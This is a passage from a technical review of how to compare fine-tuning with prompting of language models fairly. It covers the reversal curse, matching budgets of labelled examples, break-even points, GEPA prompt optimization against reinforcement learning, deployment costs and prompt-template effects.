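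A small invented case shows how loss and AUC can disagree.

| Invented losses | Grammatical strings | Ungrammatical strings | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 0.50, 0.56 | 0.52, 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Prompted model | 0.70, 0.76 | 0.90, 0.95 | 1.00 |

The fine-tuned model has the lower loss on grammatical strings, but it ranks only three of the four possible pairs correctly, while the prompted model ranks all four correctly. Each AUC compares losses computed with the same weights and the same preceding text, so anything that shifts all of a model's losses equally does not change its AUC.

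I would not go as far as Ghosh and colleagues in ruling out loss. The two methods differ in that prompting changes the input while fine-tuning changes the weights, so it is odd to treat that difference as a confound.

 

Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, compare the two methods by loss, measuring how many bits each saves on new questions relative to the same model without examples. They prove that the expected difference in savings equals the difference in how far the two sets of predictions lie from the true probabilities. For a single model, a lower expected loss therefore means better predictions. But some of the saving can come from what Chlon and Huang call prior repair. For instance, examples can teach the model the format or the range of possible answers even when they carry no information about the question. Loss is a reasonable measure of prediction, but the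 discriminative test is better for finding out whether a model has learned the rules.

Ghosh and colleagues also fault the OPT study for using a score that is not comparable across methods. This criticism seems mistaken, because Mosbach and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right label was more probable than the wrong one under the same weights and prompt. The discriminative test makes the same kind of comparison.

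### Results on familiar and changed languages

With enough training strings, such as 512, every fine-tuned model reached an AUC above 0.99. Prompting results varied much more. With up to 32 strings, the most that fit into every model's input, the average AUC for each model family ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. Newer or larger models were not always better. For example, Llama-3.1-8B did worse than the older Llama-2-7B.

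Fine-tuning beat prompting in most models when both methods had the same number of strings, and its lead grew with more strings. Prompting came close in Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. Longer prompts did not close the gap. Ghosh and colleagues tried prompts of up to 1,536 strings (about 77,000 tokens) and found that even models that could take more strings stopped improving before their context window was full.

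Since fine-tuning brought all the models to about the same level, the size of the adaptation effect depended mostly on how well each one performed when prompted. Researchers would find a small effect if they ran this control only on Qwen-2.5-7B and a large one if they ran it only on Llama-3.1-8B. They therefore need to run it on the model they are making claims about, rather than borrow an effect from another study.

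To test the methods on unfamiliar data, Ghosh and colleagues changed between one and five rules of the grammar after the models had learned it, for example by replacing "1 2 3" with "1 3 2". Both methods did well only on the language with one changed rule, and they performed about equally on all five languages. This tie is not very surprising, because the examples contained no information about the new rules for either method to learn.

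The tie also did not appear in ordinary language. On MNLI, fine-tuning was better both on the kinds of text the models had trained on and on other kinds. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that some models had seen MNLI before, since Qwen-2.5-7B did far better than the rest and came out six years after the dataset. They also point out that changing the kind of text made little difference to the scores, so the kinds may not differ much for a language model. That is plausible, but the only evidence for the tie still comes from artificial languages.

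Rewriting the same grammar in very rare tokens hurt prompting badly and fine-tuning much less. Unusual codes or notation in a field may therefore favour fine-tuning, largely regardless of how hard the field's tasks are. All these results come from full fine-tuning of models without instruction tuning, with one learning rate per model family, so LoRA or instruction-tuned models could behave differently.

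### The reversal curse

The experiments so far teach a model how to do a task. Fine-tuning can also teach it facts, and here the two methods differ much more. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came first for 30 celebrities, the description always came first for another 30, and both orders appeared for a final 30. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases per order, which made 3,600 documents.

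They then asked about the celebrities in both directions. In a separate test, they put a fact into the prompt of the original GPT-3 and asked for it in reverse. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers from the largest version.

| Order of the fact | Fine-tuned, asked in the same direction | Fine-tuned, asked in reverse | Fact in the prompt, asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0 | 0.0 | 100 |
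| Description first | 96.7 | 0.1 | 100 |

Berglund and colleagues named this failure the reversal curse. The fine-tuned model gave the correct name no more probability than a random one, so it had not learned even a weak association in the other direction. They tried other training settings, other model sizes, a Llama model and a dataset of 40,000 documents, but none of these helped. The training data also included facts about 30 celebrities in both orders, which could have taught the model that such statements are reversible, but this did not help either.

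The contrast shows that GPT-3 could reverse a statement in its prompt, but the prompted model had an easier task. Its prompt contained the one fact it needed and three solved examples of reversing a fact, whereas the fine-tuned model had to recall the fact from everything it had trained on.

### Putting the whole training set in the prompt

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) made the comparison more equal in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents and gave an untuned version the same documents in its prompt. On the celebrity data, the prompted model was almost always right and the fine-tuned model was almost always wrong.

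The fine-tuned model scored near zero at picking the most probable of four names, whereas guessing would have been right a quarter of the time. Lampinen and colleagues explain that the model always preferred names that had come after their descriptions in training, whatever the question was. Its low score is therefore partly due to which wrong answers were included in the test.

They also built three datasets with nonsense words, so that the model could not know the answers already.

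| Training material | What the test required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each in ten examples | Choosing the correct reversed comparison | Prompting was ahead, but by less than on the celebrities |
| 69 pairs of statements such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." | Choosing the conclusion that follows, from six options | Prompting was far ahead, though fine-tuning beat guessing |
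| 2,200 short articles about 110 invented categories and their properties | Rephrasing or reversing facts, combining them, and reasoning about categories with only one known fact | Prompting was ahead overall, but barely on the categories with one known fact |

In the last dataset, fine-tuning did better than guessing even on reversed facts. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model could also infer the answer from related facts. For example, a model that has learned that eagles have wings may connect eagles with birds even if it has only seen "birds include eagles". The reversal curse is thus most severe for isolated facts.

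The two methods did not always use the same amount of data. For the largest datasets, the prompt contained only one in eight documents, because the model handled longer prompts poorly. This may have been only a small disadvantage, since the documents repeated many facts, and the prompted model still outperformed the fine-tuned one.

With Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, a smaller model, prompting did worse than fine-tuning on some tests, including combining facts. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense also lowered the prompted score considerably, which fits prompted models' trouble with rare tokens in the artificial languages. On a made-up mathematical procedure, prompting was better with few examples but gained little from additional ones, while fine-tuning kept improving.

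Fine-tuning also worked much better with different training data. Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the documents and write out what follows from them, including reversed statements, and added this text to the training set. The fine-tuned model then often matched or beat the prompted one. So weights can store a fact in both directions if the training text states it in both directions. Researchers who report that fine-tuning failed should therefore describe how they prepared the data, since a few added sentences might have prevented the failure.

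Newer models still have the problem. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on similar data. Ordinary fine-tuning failed on the reversed celebrity questions even with 16 attempts at each. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length before answering. The model learned to list names it remembered and check whether each one's description matched, which requires recall only in the direction it had trained on. This helped, but putting the documents in the prompt still worked clearly better. On questions that required combining two facts, the fine-tuned model with reasoning did about as well as the prompted model.

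### Why earlier studies disagreed

Some earlier studies fine-tuned one model and prompted another. Liu and colleagues reported 72.4% accuracy for a fine-tuned version of T0, a model already trained to follow prompts for many tasks, against 66.6% for the much larger GPT-3, which they prompted. They also tested T0 without further training or examples, and it scored 66.9%. Fine-tuning therefore accounts for 5.5 points of the 5.8-point lead, and the difference between the models for only 0.3. Without this extra test, nobody could have known that the mismatch in models hardly affected the conclusion in this case.

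Other studies fine-tuned their models too little. *Deeper Insights Without Updates* (2024) found that prompting was much better than fine-tuning at detecting patterns hidden in a set of examples. According to Ghosh and colleagues, that study fine-tuned for only one pass over the data. In their own experiments, fine-tuning worked best after a median of 7.5 passes for Llama 2, 12 for OPT and 37 for Llama 3. A single pass would have made fine-tuning look much worse than it is. Awadalla and colleagues, who found in 2022 that prompted models cope better with unfamiliar questions, used two to five passes.

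The studies also used different test conditions. Some gave the prompted model hundreds of examples, and others asked about obscure facts or measured social bias. Ghosh and colleagues note that a prompted model has an advantage in such settings because it keeps its general abilities, while fine-tuning can make a model forget some of them.

Even the studies that used the same model for both methods got different results on unfamiliar data. Fine-tuning was competitive with prompting on HANS, the methods tied on the changed grammars, and prompting did better on reversed facts. These results are compatible because the tests required different things. HANS uses the same task as the training examples, but with sentence pairs for which a shortcut gives the wrong answer. The changed grammars have rules that did not appear in the examples. A reversed fact follows logically from the training text, and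 a model with that text in its prompt can infer the fact when answering.

### How the choice of test can decide the winner

Suppose a company's spare-parts manuals always give the part number first and then the function. The company fine-tunes a model on the manuals and compares it with the same model given the manuals in its prompt. In this invented case, the prompted model answers 90% of questions correctly, whether the question gives the part number or the function. The fine-tuned model gets 96% right when the question gives the part number, but only 10% when it gives the function and the answer is the part.

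If $r$ is the share of questions that ask for the part, the fine-tuned model's overall score is $96 - 86r$. It wins by 6 points when $r$ is zero and loses when $r$ exceeds 7%. The people who wrote the test may not have considered $r$. If they took their questions from the manuals, they probably followed the manuals' order and so wrote a test on which the fine-tuned model scores higher.

A single average can hide this, so researchers should report such groups of questions separately. They should choose the mix of questions before seeing any results, based on what users will ask. For a classification task, it makes sense to include cases where likely shortcuts fail, as HANS does. For a model meant to know a field, the test should include questions that reverse or combine facts from the training text. Researchers can also give the fine-tuned model the documents in its prompt, since users can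 combine the two methods.

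## Matching labelled examples, tuning effort and cost

Testing both methods on one model removes the difference between models, but one method may still get far more resources than the other. The fine-tuned model may have been trained on thousands of labelled examples while the prompted one was given five. Or a researcher may have spent a week on the prompt and accepted the default training settings. A fair comparison therefore needs a budget for each method that covers labelled examples, tuning effort and money.

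### Counting every labelled example

Examples used to choose prompts, learning rates and checkpoints are easy to overlook because they appear in neither the training set nor the prompt. The table shows the budget of an invented study.

| | Fine-tuned model | Prompted model |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 400 | 0 |
| Shots in the prompt | 0 | 5 |
| Examples used for choosing | 105 | 500 |
| Total labelled examples | 505 | 505 |
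| Options compared | 20 training runs | 20 prompts |

Getting the prompted model's score took 505 labelled examples, so the fair comparison is with fine-tuning on 505 examples, even though many papers would call the score a "5-shot" result.

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, made this argument against the few-shot studies of the time, which had used many held-out examples to choose prompts and settings. They tested what they called true few-shot learning, where the researcher must choose a prompt using only the few examples at hand. They tried two methods of choosing. Cross-validation puts some of the examples in the prompt, tests on the rest, and rotates them. Minimum description length favours the prompt under which the model best predicts each example from the ones before it. On average, both methods were only slightly better than picking a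 prompt at random and much worse than choosing on held-out examples. Perez and colleagues concluded that earlier work had greatly overestimated what models can do with a few examples.

A rough calculation shows how much the 500 extra examples can be worth. Suppose the true accuracies of the 20 prompts are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, and the researcher picks the prompt that scores best on $n$ validation examples. If the scoring errors are independent, the chosen prompt beats the average prompt by about

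$$1.87 \cdot \frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + \sigma^2/n}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the score on a single question, and 1.87 is the expected maximum of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution. If $s$ is 5 points and the average accuracy is 70%, $\sigma$ is about 46 points, and choosing a prompt gains 8.6 points with 500 examples and 2.2 with five. All the prompts are tested on the same questions, so in practice their errors are correlated and choosing the best one is somewhat easier than calculated here.

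Some prompting methods need more labelled examples than appear in the prompt. In *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct sort bank customers' questions from the Banking77 dataset into 77 types. In their best setting, software filled each prompt with the 77 examples in the dataset most similar to the new question. Each prompt held 77 examples, but somebody had to label the whole dataset first.

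### Unequal budgets in a clinical study

Baroian (2025), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning or In-Context Learning?*, compared several ways of finding medical terms in 1,250 forum posts about two drugs. The models had to mark every mention of a drug, side effect, disease, symptom or other finding. Baroian limited GPT-4o's training set to 100 posts, partly to stay within a $20 budget for OpenAI's API and partly to follow OpenAI's advice on training data.

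| | Labelled posts for training or prompting | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT Base, fine-tuned | Over 1,000 | 0.605 |
| BioClinicalBERT, fine-tuned | Over 1,000 | 0.618 |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | Over 1,000 | 0.645 |
| GPT-4o, long prompt | 5 | 0.787 |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | A few short examples | 0.831 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned with the long prompt | 100 | 0.871 |

Baroian gives the figure as over 1,000, but that looks too high. The study used 64% of the data for training, which would be 800 posts, and another 16% for validation.

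GPT-4o beat the BERT models with far fewer labels, so the unequal budgets don't undermine its win. If the BERT models had won, their extra labels might have explained the result.

The difference in tuning effort is more of a problem. Baroian trained all three BERT models with the same learning rate for five passes over the training data and did no further tuning, to keep the comparison fair. But Baroian revised GPT-4o's prompt at least once, after seeing it produce hundreds of extra labels for a single post. The shared BERT settings may also suit some models better than others, and Baroian suspects that they held RoBERTa-large back.

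The measured gain from fine-tuning GPT-4o depends on the baseline prompt. GPT-4o fine-tuned with the long prompt scored 8.4 points higher than the untuned model with the same prompt, but only 4.0 points higher than the untuned model with the short prompt. Baroian did not fine-tune GPT-4o with the short prompt, so the results don't show whether combining the two would have improved the score further.

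The number of posts also doesn't show how many labels each category has. The corpus has about seven labelled terms per post, but only 275 symptoms in all. A random sample of 100 posts would contain about 22 symptoms, and a sample of five would contain about one. Studies with rare categories should report the number of labels per category as well as the number of documents.

### Three ways to match the budgets

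Researchers can match the budgets in three ways, which answer different questions.

| Design | What the researcher does | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Equal examples | Gives both methods the same $n$ labelled examples, including those used for choosing | Which method makes better use of $n$ examples |
| Learning curves | Repeats the comparison for many values of $n$ | How the answer changes with $n$ |
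| Each method at its best | Gives each method the data and search it benefits from, and reports both budgets | What each method can achieve when well resourced |

The weakness of the equal-examples design is that the choice of $n$ can decide the winner. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, trace much of the disagreement among earlier studies to this choice. Small models matched or beat large prompted models in studies that fine-tuned them on a full dataset, but did much worse in studies that gave both sides the same 4 to 32 examples.

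Learning curves also show when more labelling stops being worthwhile. In *Laboratory-Scale AI* (2024), Wolfe, Slaughter and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to summarise doctor-patient conversations. After 240 training examples, a fifth of the data, it scored 0.79, within 0.02 of its best. Fact-checking climate claims needed more data, with Mistral-7B's accuracy rising from 0.71 after 2,000 examples to 0.75 after all 4,298.

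Comparing each method at its best suits questions about deployment or a model's potential. It also leaves the most room for bias, because researchers tend to work harder on the method they are proposing. Unless a paper reports the effort spent on each method, readers can't tell whether one did better because it is a better method or because it was tuned more.

If the budget allows, learning curves are the best choice because they provide most of what the other designs do. The two curves can be compared at the same $n$ to see how the methods perform with equal numbers of examples, and the highest point of each curve is that method's best result with the data available.

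### Break-even points

A break-even point is the number of labelled examples at which a fine-tuned model overtakes a prompted one. Pecher and colleagues looked for this point on eight English classification datasets. They fine-tuned the small encoders BERT and RoBERTa on training sets ranging from 10 examples to the full dataset. They also prompted larger models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B, with and without examples. They ran each fine-tuning experiment 100 times and most of the others 20 times, with different random data splits and examples.

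Let $\bar F_n$ and $\bar P_n$ be the average scores of the fine-tuned and prompted models with $n$ labelled examples, and $s_F$ and $s_P$ the standard deviations between runs. Pecher and colleagues define two break-even points as the smallest $n$ that satisfies

$$\bar F_n > \bar P_n \quad \text{(average)}, \qquad \bar F_n - s_F > \bar P_n + s_P \quad \text{(average and variance)}$$

Suppose fine-tuning averages 80 with a standard deviation of 4, and prompting averages 78 with a standard deviation of 3. Fine-tuning has passed the first point but not the second, which would require a lead of more than 7 points. More training data usually helps by raising fine-tuning's average and reducing the variation between its runs.

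The table gives both break-even points for the best model of each kind. A dash means fine-tuning did not reach the second point even with the full dataset.

| Dataset | Classes | Against prompting without examples | Against few-shot prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, sentiment | 2 | 350, then 900 | 9,000, then 20,000 |
| MRPC, paraphrases | 2 | 350, then 500 | 375, then 700 |
| CoLA, grammar | 2 | 350, then 700 | 500, then – |
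| BoolQ, yes/no questions | 2 | 4,250, then 6,000 | 5,000, then – |
| AG News, news topics | 4 | 40, then 60 | 300, then 800 |
| TREC, question types | 6 | 30, then 50 | 250, then 600 |
| SNIPS, user intents | 7 | 30, then 40 | 50, then – |
| DBPedia, topics | 14 | 40, then 40 | 50, then 100 |

Pecher and colleagues report that fine-tuned models need 100 labelled examples on average to match prompted ones, and 100–200% more once variance is taken into account. These averages are not much use for planning a study, because the first break-even point against few-shot prompting ranges from 50 to 9,000 examples, with a median of about 340. The tasks with only two classes needed the most data, perhaps because three of the four also require a closer understanding of language than sorting by topic does.

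The second break-even point matters most to someone who will train or prompt a model only once. If scores vary normally between runs, a single run of each method is equally likely to favour either one at the first point. At the second, it still favours the method that is worse on average between 8% and 16% of the time. Researchers who want to know which method is better on average can do more runs, which makes the averages more precise but does not reduce the spread that defines the second point. On SNIPS, fine-tuning was better on average from 50 examples, but even 15,000 were not enough to outweigh the variation in few-shot prompting.

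The fine-tuned encoders are also different models from the prompted ones, so these break-even points reflect differences between models as well as between methods. Pecher and colleagues also fine-tuned some of the larger models, such as Mistral-7B. With 10 labelled examples, these did almost as well as with the full dataset, and they beat the larger models that had no fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may therefore break even with far fewer examples when both methods use the same model, although these fine-tuned models also had solved examples in their prompts.

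All the models also used the same prompt, which Pecher and colleagues had developed on Mistral-7B. Better prompts for the other models would probably move the break-even points towards more labelled examples.

### Where more shots stop helping

With newer models, researchers can draw long learning curves for prompting as well. The curves usually flatten or fall long before fine-tuning's do.

On Banking77, Upasani and colleagues found that accuracy rose until the prompt held 50 to 70 examples for each of the 77 query types, or 3,850 to 5,390 in total. Reordering the examples changed accuracy by 2–3%. With a larger Llama model, accuracy rose sooner but fell at the longest prompt. Translation improved only slightly with more examples. On difficult science questions, where each example included a full chain of reasoning, performance stopped improving after four examples.

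Other tasks levelled off sooner than Banking77. In *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (2025), a study of algebra problems, performance levelled off at about 10 examples and mostly declined beyond 50. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) found that performance rose, peaked and then declined for every model tested, with a sharp drop above 900 examples. In the same study, three examples in the prompt did as well as fine-tuning on 5,000, but fine-tuning kept improving with more data. Banking77 may have needed so many examples because it has so many types to tell apart.

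The limit also depends on how the model was trained. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) gave an ordinary Qwen model up to 512 rows of a data table as examples and asked it to classify a new row. It also tested a version of the model with continued pretraining for many-shot prompts, as well as a conventional method, a random forest trained on the same rows.

| Accuracy | 8 examples | 64 examples | 512 examples |
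|---|---|---|---|
| Sylvine dataset: ordinary Qwen | 0.607 | 0.610 | 0.599 |
| Sylvine dataset: Qwen with extra pretraining | 0.557 | 0.808 | 0.840 |
| Sylvine dataset: random forest | 0.599 | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| Splice dataset: ordinary Qwen | 0.411 | 0.429 | 0.487 |
| Splice dataset: Qwen with extra pretraining | 0.467 | 0.505 | 0.530 |
| Splice dataset: random forest | 0.461 | 0.705 | 0.906 |

On Sylvine, the ordinary Qwen learned nothing from 504 more examples, while the version with extra pretraining learned a lot. On Splice, neither learned much, although the random forest's results show the examples contained plenty of information. A flat learning curve can therefore reflect a limit of the model rather than the data.

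In an equal-examples comparison, the prompted model should be allowed to use fewer shots than the budget permits. Pecher and colleagues reported the best few-shot score for any number of shots up to $n$. This favours prompting, because choosing the number of shots in practice would require labelled examples.

### How GEPA improves a prompt

Labelled examples that don't fit usefully into the prompt can still guide a search for better instructions, and that search needs a budget too. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) introduced a widely studied program for this search, *GEPA* (short for Genetic-Pareto). They measure its effort in rollouts, where a rollout is one run of the system on one question, followed by scoring.

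GEPA starts with a simple prompt and two sets of labelled examples, one for feedback and one for validation. It first scores the starting prompt on every validation example. Then it repeats the following steps until it has used up its rollouts:

1. Pick a prompt from the pool of candidates.
2. Run it on three random feedback examples, and record the model's reasoning, its outputs and comments on what went wrong, such as an error message or a list of missing documents.
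3. Show all this to a language model and ask it to write better instructions.
4. Run the new prompt on the same three examples, and drop it if the score has not improved.
5. If the score has improved, test the new prompt on the whole validation set and add it to the pool.

At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average validation score.

The first step picks a prompt to improve, which need not be the best so far. Suppose prompt A solves validation examples 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves only example 4, and prompt C solves examples 1 and 2. GEPA drops C, because A solves everything that C does and more. It keeps B despite its low average, because B solves an example that no other prompt does. It then picks A three times out of four and B the rest of the time. In tests on four tasks with the open-weight model Qwen3 8B, this rule gained 12.4 points over the starting prompt, whereas always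 improving the best prompt gained 6.1.

The prompts GEPA produces consist mostly of instructions and may contain no solved examples, so a paper could describe them as zero-shot. But on three of the six tasks Agrawal and colleagues used, GEPA had 150 labelled examples for feedback and 300 for validation.

### GEPA against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with reinforcement learning on Qwen3 8B. The reinforcement learning runs trained a LoRA adapter for 500 steps, with four questions per step and 12 answers per question, for a total of 24,000 rollouts per task.

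| Score | Starting prompt | Reinforcement learning | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, questions that need several articles | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer, finding articles to check a claim | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| IFBench, following precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| PUPA, removing private details from requests | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
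| AIME-2025, competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math, mathematics | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA scored 6 points higher than reinforcement learning on average, with up to 35 times fewer rollouts. The lead comes almost entirely from HotpotQA and HoVer. Over the other four tasks, GEPA was ahead by less than one point on average. On HotpotQA and HoVer, GEPA's feedback listed the documents that the system had failed to find, while reinforcement learning received only a score. Using this feedback is a real advantage of working with text, but it means that GEPA got more information from the same number of labelled examples.

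The figure of 35 comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. The full search used 3,593 rollouts, about seven times fewer than reinforcement learning. GEPA also gained least over the starting prompt on IFBench, improving by 1.7 points, equivalent to five of 294 test questions.

A later study by Tiwari and colleagues, which used the same program and also Qwen3 8B, found the opposite. Prompt optimization alone performed well below reinforcement learning.

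| Accuracy (%) | Starting prompt | GEPA alone | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeIO, predicting a program's output | 22.8 | 30.2 | 41.4 |
| HoVer-hard, finding articles to check difficult claims | 2.6 | 10.1 | 19.7 |

A poor implementation of GEPA is an unlikely explanation, because Lakshya Agrawal is a lead author of both papers. GEPA also used GPT-5.2, a much stronger model than Qwen3 8B, to write its prompts. LoRA probably doesn't explain the difference in the first study either, because GEPA's lead was similar when Agrawal and colleagues trained all the weights on a version of HoVer.

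The rollout budgets are a more likely reason. Tiwari and colleagues took the CodeIO score after 1,100 training steps of 256 rollouts each. That is 281,600 rollouts, almost 12 times as many as reinforcement learning used in the GEPA study. Their standard GEPA pass allowed 960. Reinforcement learning on CodeIO therefore had nearly 300 times as many rollouts as a standard GEPA pass, compared with about six times as many in the earlier study.

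The tasks differ as well. The HoVer system in the GEPA study searched in up to three rounds and had four prompts to improve. On HoVer-hard, the model writes a single search query, so there is only one prompt to improve. In both studies, training the weights seems to work better than improving prompts for mathematics. Reinforcement learning did better on AIME, and Tiwari and colleagues report that almost all their improvement in mathematics came from the weights, though they suspect that their mathematics model was poor at following instructions.

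The two studies are compatible if prompt optimization improves quickly and then levels off, while reinforcement learning improves slowly but for longer. Testing this properly would require running both methods at several matched budgets on the same tasks. The methods can also be combined. Tiwari and colleagues alternated between them and scored 43.7% on CodeIO and 22.9% on HoVer-hard, better than either method alone.

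### Small search budgets and transfer to other tasks

A claim to have optimized a prompt means little unless it states the size of the search. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, gave six optimizers 250 model calls per search. They ran each optimizer on five models and seven benchmarks with three random seeds, for a total of 105 searches per optimizer. One of the optimizers, GEPA, returned the starting prompt unchanged in 86% of its searches. Its first step was usually to score that prompt on 300 validation examples, which takes more calls than the budget allowed.

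This depends partly on settings, since GEPA can run with a smaller validation set, as Agrawal and colleagues suggest. But smaller sets give noisier scores. On one difficult benchmark, a score from 10 questions had a standard error of about 15 points, so a search could easily prefer a worse prompt. Liu, Wang and colleagues propose an optimizer that measures how noisy the scores are before deciding how many examples to use. It returned the starting prompt in 13% of searches and had the best average score on all five models. Studies that use prompt optimization should report the number of calls and whether the final prompt differs from the starting prompt.

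Optimizing a prompt for one task mostly doesn't help with others. Liu, Wang and colleagues optimized prompts for five tasks with the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B and tried each prompt on the other four. On average, the prompts raised scores by 7.1 points on their own task and lowered them by 0.3 on the others. The exceptions were two instruction-following tasks, where each task's prompt improved scores on the other, by 12 and 19 points. An organisation with ten unrelated tasks can therefore expect to pay for ten searches.

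Prompts carried over better to another model on the same task. Agrawal and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini the prompts that GEPA had found for Qwen3 8B. These prompts scored 9.0 points higher than the starting prompts, while prompts optimized for GPT-4.1 mini itself scored 12.2 points higher. Reusing another model's prompts can therefore improve on the starting prompts, but the model may still score a few points lower than it would with prompts optimized for it.

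### When fine-tuning becomes cheaper

An organisation pays for training once but pays for a long prompt with every query. If fine-tuning costs $T$ to set up and $c_F$ per query, and prompting costs $S$ to set up and $c_P$ per query, the totals meet after

$$q^* = \frac{T - S}{c_P - c_F}$$

queries. Suppose the same open-weight model serves both methods at $0.20 per million input tokens, and each question has 300 tokens. Fine-tuning costs $60, including failed trial runs. Working out the prompt costs $10, and the prompt contains 50 examples of 200 tokens each. These examples add 10,000 tokens, or $0.002, to every query. The totals meet after $50 / 0.002 = 25{,}000$ queries, when each method has cost $61.50, leaving aside the output, which costs the same for both.

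The answer is very sensitive to the assumptions.

| Change to the invented example | Extra cost of prompting per query | Queries until the totals meet |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.0020 | 25,000 |
| The provider stores the examples and charges a tenth of the price for them | $0.0002 | 250,000 |
| Fine-tuning needs 450 more labels, at $0.50 each | $0.0020 | 137,500 |
| A $15 search replaces the examples with 1,000 tokens of instructions | $0.0002 | 225,000 |

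The $15 search cost is realistic, since GEPA's searches for GPT-4.1 mini cost $86 for six tasks, or about $14 each. Counting examples matters for cost too, because the additional labels in the row with extra labels, at $0.50 each, cost almost four times as much as the training.

Measured cost differences often combine the savings from fine-tuning with those from using a smaller model. Wolfe and colleagues classified 1,535 claims about climate for $0.31 with a fine-tuned Mistral-7B, compared with $2.65 for GPT-4-Turbo at 2024 prices. That calculation assumed no examples in GPT-4-Turbo's prompt, so the whole difference came from the models and how they were hosted, not from removing examples. For accuracy, Wolfe and colleagues compared Mistral's 0.75 with GPT-4-Turbo's 0.72 using three examples, which would have cost more than $2.65.

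Hosting costs can also reverse the result. Some organisations have to rent a server for their fine-tuned model and pay for it even when it is idle. At $1 an hour, the server costs $24 a day, while the prompted model in the example costs about $0.002 per query. Below roughly 11,650 queries a day, the prompted model is cheaper, however long the organisation uses it.

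## Choosing prompt templates and scoring answers

Two models can get the same labelled examples and the same tuning effort and still be tested unequally, because the wording of the test questions and the rules for which outputs count as correct can favour one of them. Many studies give every model an identical prompt, which can be unfair because a fine-tuned model has learned the template in its training data, and researchers have often developed the prompt on the model they are proposing.

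### Why the same prompt can favour one model

Even a model's official chat format can produce a baseline that is too low. *CaLLM* (2026), a study of models that learn a series of tasks, tested the same untuned Gemma 3 model with two templates. On one set of tasks, the model averaged 0.31 with a template from another model, Alpaca, and 0.21 with Gemma's own chat format. On a second set, the averages were almost equal, at 0.34 and 0.35, though some tasks scored higher with one template and some with the other. The study used the Alpaca result as its baseline. Using the chat format result instead would have made any fine-tuned model's gain on the first set look 0.10 larger.

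A poor template would do little harm to a comparison if it hurt all models equally. The score of model $m$ with template $t$ can be written as

$$s_{m,t} = a_m + b_t + c_{m,t}$$

where $a_m$ is the model's average over all templates, $b_t$ is how much easier or harder the template is for models in general, and $c_{m,t}$ is how well this template suits this model. Giving two models the same template removes $b_t$ from the difference between them. It leaves $c_{m,t}$, which is likely to be large for a fine-tuned model tested on its own training template.

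Even closely related models can work best with different templates. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks with about 5,000 reworded instructions. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% on average and raised that of Flan-T5-XL, a larger model from the same family, by 46%. One model ranked first on a task with one wording and ninth with another. On 15 of 25 tasks, they found two wordings that ranked the models in mostly opposite orders. These were the most extreme pairs among roughly 200 wordings per task, so two wordings picked at random would usually rank the models more similarly.

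The strongest recent models seem less sensitive to prompt wording. *CombEval* (2026) posed counting problems in two wordings and gave credit only if a model solved both versions. This lowered GPT-5.5's score by 0.76%, while weaker models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 lost more. The result is somewhat reassuring for models used through an API, but it doesn't apply to the small open-weight models that researchers usually fine-tune.

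### Three policies for choosing prompts

Researchers can use one prompt for all models, choose a prompt for each model, or average over many prompts.

| Policy | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed prompt | How well would each model work in a prompt that already exists? | The prompt may suit one model better |
| Best prompt for each model | How well could each model do if developers worked on its prompt? | Choosing takes labelled examples and computation |
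| Average over many prompts | How well does each model handle the wordings that different users write? | The result depends on which wordings are included |

The choice can change the winner. In the invented example below, the researcher trained the fine-tuned model on template 1.

| Invented accuracy (%) | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 | Template 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 84 | 78 | 70 | 76 | 77 |
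| Prompted model | 74 | 82 | 79 | 81 | 79 |

If both models use template 1, the fine-tuned model leads by 10 points. If each uses its best template, the lead shrinks to 2 points. On average over the four templates, the fine-tuned model trails by 2.

A fixed prompt can be a reasonable choice, though it is hard to defend when one of the models has trained on it. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers of HELM, a widely used collection of benchmarks, chose simple, generic prompts to encourage models that do not need "model-specific incantations". A fixed prompt also suits an organisation that wants to replace one model with another without rewriting its prompts.

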